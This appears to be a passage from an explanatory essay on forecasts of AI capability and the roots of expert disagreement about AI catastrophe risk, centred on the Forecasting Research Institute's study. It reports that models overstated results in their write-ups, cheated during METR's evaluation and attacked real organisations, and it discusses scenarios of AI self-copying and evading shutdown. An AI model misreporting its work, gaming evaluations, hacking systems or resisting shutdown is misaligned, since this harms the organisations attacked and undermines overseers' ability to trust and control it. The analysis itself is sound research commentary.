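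Yet the same generation of models does much worse at some ordinary research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

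In November Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. Still, graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

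METR found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can check the answers. Lean can accept or reject a proof almost immediately, but nobody can write a program that reliably scores a new research direction, and people may need years to find out whether it was a good one. Much of the disagreement about dates is about whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to tasks a computer can't check. If it does, *AI 2027* could be roughly right. If each kind of judgment needs its own slow source of feedback, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, AI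 could keep improving at mathematics for years without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

Companies' own milestones can hide this difference. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set the goal a year earlier and, by its own measurements, met it on time. But people still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

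### From capability to control

The claim that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about is now hard to defend, though 42 per cent of experts in Field's survey agreed with it. Even LEAP's cautious median implies roughly a one-in-five chance of a very demanding kind of AGI by 2039, and the panel's experts have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. Systems well short of AGI can also be dangerous. The models that broke into real companies in the summer of 2026, for example, could not have done every office job better than a professional.

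Greater capability does not by itself make a system uncontrollable. A model that can do a month of work might do exactly what its users want throughout, and its power would still depend on the access they gave it. Weak judgment may prevent a model from carrying out a long and subtle plan against its developers, but Anthropic thinks it also contributed to attacks by the company's models on real organisations.

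METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included evidence on both the model's capability and whether it respected the limits of its task. Its time horizon, a measure of capability, might have been 11 hours or 270. Neither figure measures whether the model respected those limits, but METR also detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated.

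## Why experts with the same evidence disagree

People who have read the same papers and used the same models can still give estimates of the chance of catastrophe that differ by a factor of hundreds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed this much and had them look for the reasons. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

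### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had already run a larger tournament in 2022. The median AI expert in it gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, and neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before. For the second attempt, the institute chose people whose views were far apart and gave them more time. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

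For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued on a private forum and met in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

In these forecasts, "existential catastrophe" meant only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A machine takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to this focus, guessing that extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

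The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups understood each other. In a final survey, each listed much the same best arguments for the other side as that side listed for itself. The narrow definition was not the main obstacle to agreement either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent among the sceptics.

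### Questions that might change minds

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 questions whose answers might become clear, mostly by 2030, and the institute collected forecasts on the most promising. Each person estimated how likely a "yes" was and how great they would consider the risk if the answer turned out to be "yes". The table shows the median answers to some of these questions.

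| By 2030, will this happen? | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, sceptics | Risk if yes, concerned | Risk if yes, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
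| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question due for an answer by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if people whose judgment you respect change their minds, they have probably seen new evidence that would convince you too, which is a more charitable explanation than tribalism.

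The question about METR did most to bring the groups together, though the effect was small. Take the pair whom the study calls Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned. Their estimates were 0.2 and 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer were yes, both would worry more, Yael much more than Blake, and the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If it were no, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their views on how likely a yes is gives 22.2 per cent, so the gap they should expect is

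0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

The gap is one point narrower than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5 per cent.

Logic limits how much anyone can expect the answer to such a question to change their estimate. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently believe there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will later raise it to 1 per cent, because the average of their possible later estimates would then be above 0.1 per cent.

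A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which answers the table's question about famous mathematical problems. The sceptics had thought such a success twice as likely as the concerned group had, but hardly anyone in either group considered it important to the risk.

The question about disabling a system may have an answer too. Its rules count hacking without human direction as power-seeking, and OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Someone would still have to decide whether isolating a model counts as disabling it, and whether this model had cost the required $10 million. The attack does not settle the question about METR. Some agents collected passwords and access, but a yes also requires an evaluator to conclude that models can copy themselves and escape being switched off. A no, the answer that would bring Blake and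 Yael closer together, can't come before the end of 2030.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust them less on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to trust them less on the separate question of what very capable systems would do.

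The conditional estimates themselves are unstable. One question was about the risk after two AI disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate was 37 per cent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent when they spent about an hour.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether to use single probabilities at all, because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. If a die has one face with a star, two blank faces and three that nobody has seen, someone who counts only known stars will put the chance of rolling a star at one in six, and someone who counts every face that could have one will put it at four in six. They may still agree completely about the die. Part of the gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent could arise in this way, if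 one side counts only demonstrated dangers and the other counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

### The same machines on different timescales

Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

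Sceptics gave several reasons for the four-century gap. They expected that some important tasks would still need people, as driving has, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned group.

The groups were closest when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in people's satisfaction with their lives.

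| When AI causes one of these disasters | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The rows are medians of separate answers, so they do not add up exactly. The last row shows agreement partly because its question is broad. On whether AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, the medians were 12 and 0.02 per cent.

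These forecasts rested on different ideas of what normally happens, and each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

An estimate of the risk can reverse depending on whether it starts from the steps needed for extinction or for survival. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with an even chance, its probability is about 3 per cent. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, its probability is about 33 per cent, which leaves a 67 per cent chance of extinction. Participants on both sides reasoned in roughly these ways. Both calculations treat the steps as independent, which they seldom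 are. A government that fails to notice one warning, for example, is more likely to miss the next.

### Arguments and ways of arguing

If sceptics doubted the danger only because they didn't know the arguments, as Field's weak correlations might suggest, 80 hours of reading and debate should have changed their estimates. Their median estimate moved by 0.02 points. The study was small and its sceptics were unusually committed, so ignorance may still explain the views of people who have never considered the subject. But ignorance cannot explain why well-informed people disagree. Heads of AI companies know the arguments and warn of the danger, as that explanation would predict, but Thorstad also knows the arguments and rejects them.

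The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt described two styles of reasoning, which he called the engineering and philosophy approaches, in *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of essays that takes its title from Philip Anderson. The engineering approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. The philosophy approach starts from the limiting case of very advanced systems and may use thought experiments about behavior that no current system is capable of. Because larger systems can differ in kind from smaller ones, Steinhardt thought that machine learning researchers undervalued the philosophy approach.

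The 2023 study supports this distinction. A theoretical solution to alignment would have cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25 to 2 per cent and left the sceptics' median unchanged. A finding by METR that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would have raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold. Style of reasoning therefore helps to predict which evidence will change someone's estimate, but it is less useful for predicting which side they are on. Amodei distrusts neat theories about power-seeking and argues largely from how models have behaved, which makes him closer to an engineer in Steinhardt's sense, yet he warns of catastrophe. The distinction also does not show which style is more reliable here. Long theoretical arguments have often failed, and so have forecasts that assumed the future would resemble the past.

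### Closeness and interest

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a different pattern when he studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built the systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the accuracy figures. People who relied on the missiles but had not built them were much more confident, while opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons also had doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology dips in the middle.

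The quarrel over the black-box problem fits MacKenzie's pattern well. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz declared the problem resolved, and people who study the inside of models said that it was not. O'Donovan and colleagues believe that their survey also supports the pattern, because researchers' opinions are more varied than public debate suggests. But varied opinions don't show that researchers are uncertain, since each could be sure of their own view. The survey also compared researchers with the British public rather than with managers or investors, who should be the most confident under MacKenzie's pattern. Researchers, who are closer to the technology, were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits. Fewer than 1 per cent of them thought it could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

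The trough doesn't clearly predict what heads of AI companies will say. Amodei admits ignorance, as the theory predicts for a builder, but running a company could equally put him one step away from the building, where the theory predicts confidence. The theory is also about how sure people are, not how frightened. Yudkowsky and Soares don't build leading models, and they are surer of disaster than most people who do.

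Experts' interests can push them toward either view. An executive who calls a product dangerously powerful may impress investors and encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, while one who calls it safe may avoid regulation and lawsuits. Safety researchers depend on grants from people who take the danger seriously, and LeCun's company will do better if language models turn out to be a dead end. Critics of hype and people who warn of catastrophe also have books to sell.

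Evidence that these interests change opinions is thin. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in assessing a technology. Researchers at firms tended to say that the public worries too much, a view that would suit their employers. But they were also more likely than others to name hype as their greatest worry (7 per cent against 4), which would not suit their employers. Some people have spoken against their own interests. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

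Self-interest could explain why company heads warn about AI, but it could equally have explained their silence, so the warnings are little evidence that self-interest is the motive. A simpler explanation is that people who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason both to start an AI company and to fear what it builds. This is consistent with the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more worried about extinction and also keener on rapid development. The explanation is incomplete, because LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence and founded a company to build them, yet is not alarmed. The sceptics in the 2023 study also expected powerful AI this century, but doubted that people would lose control of it so soon.
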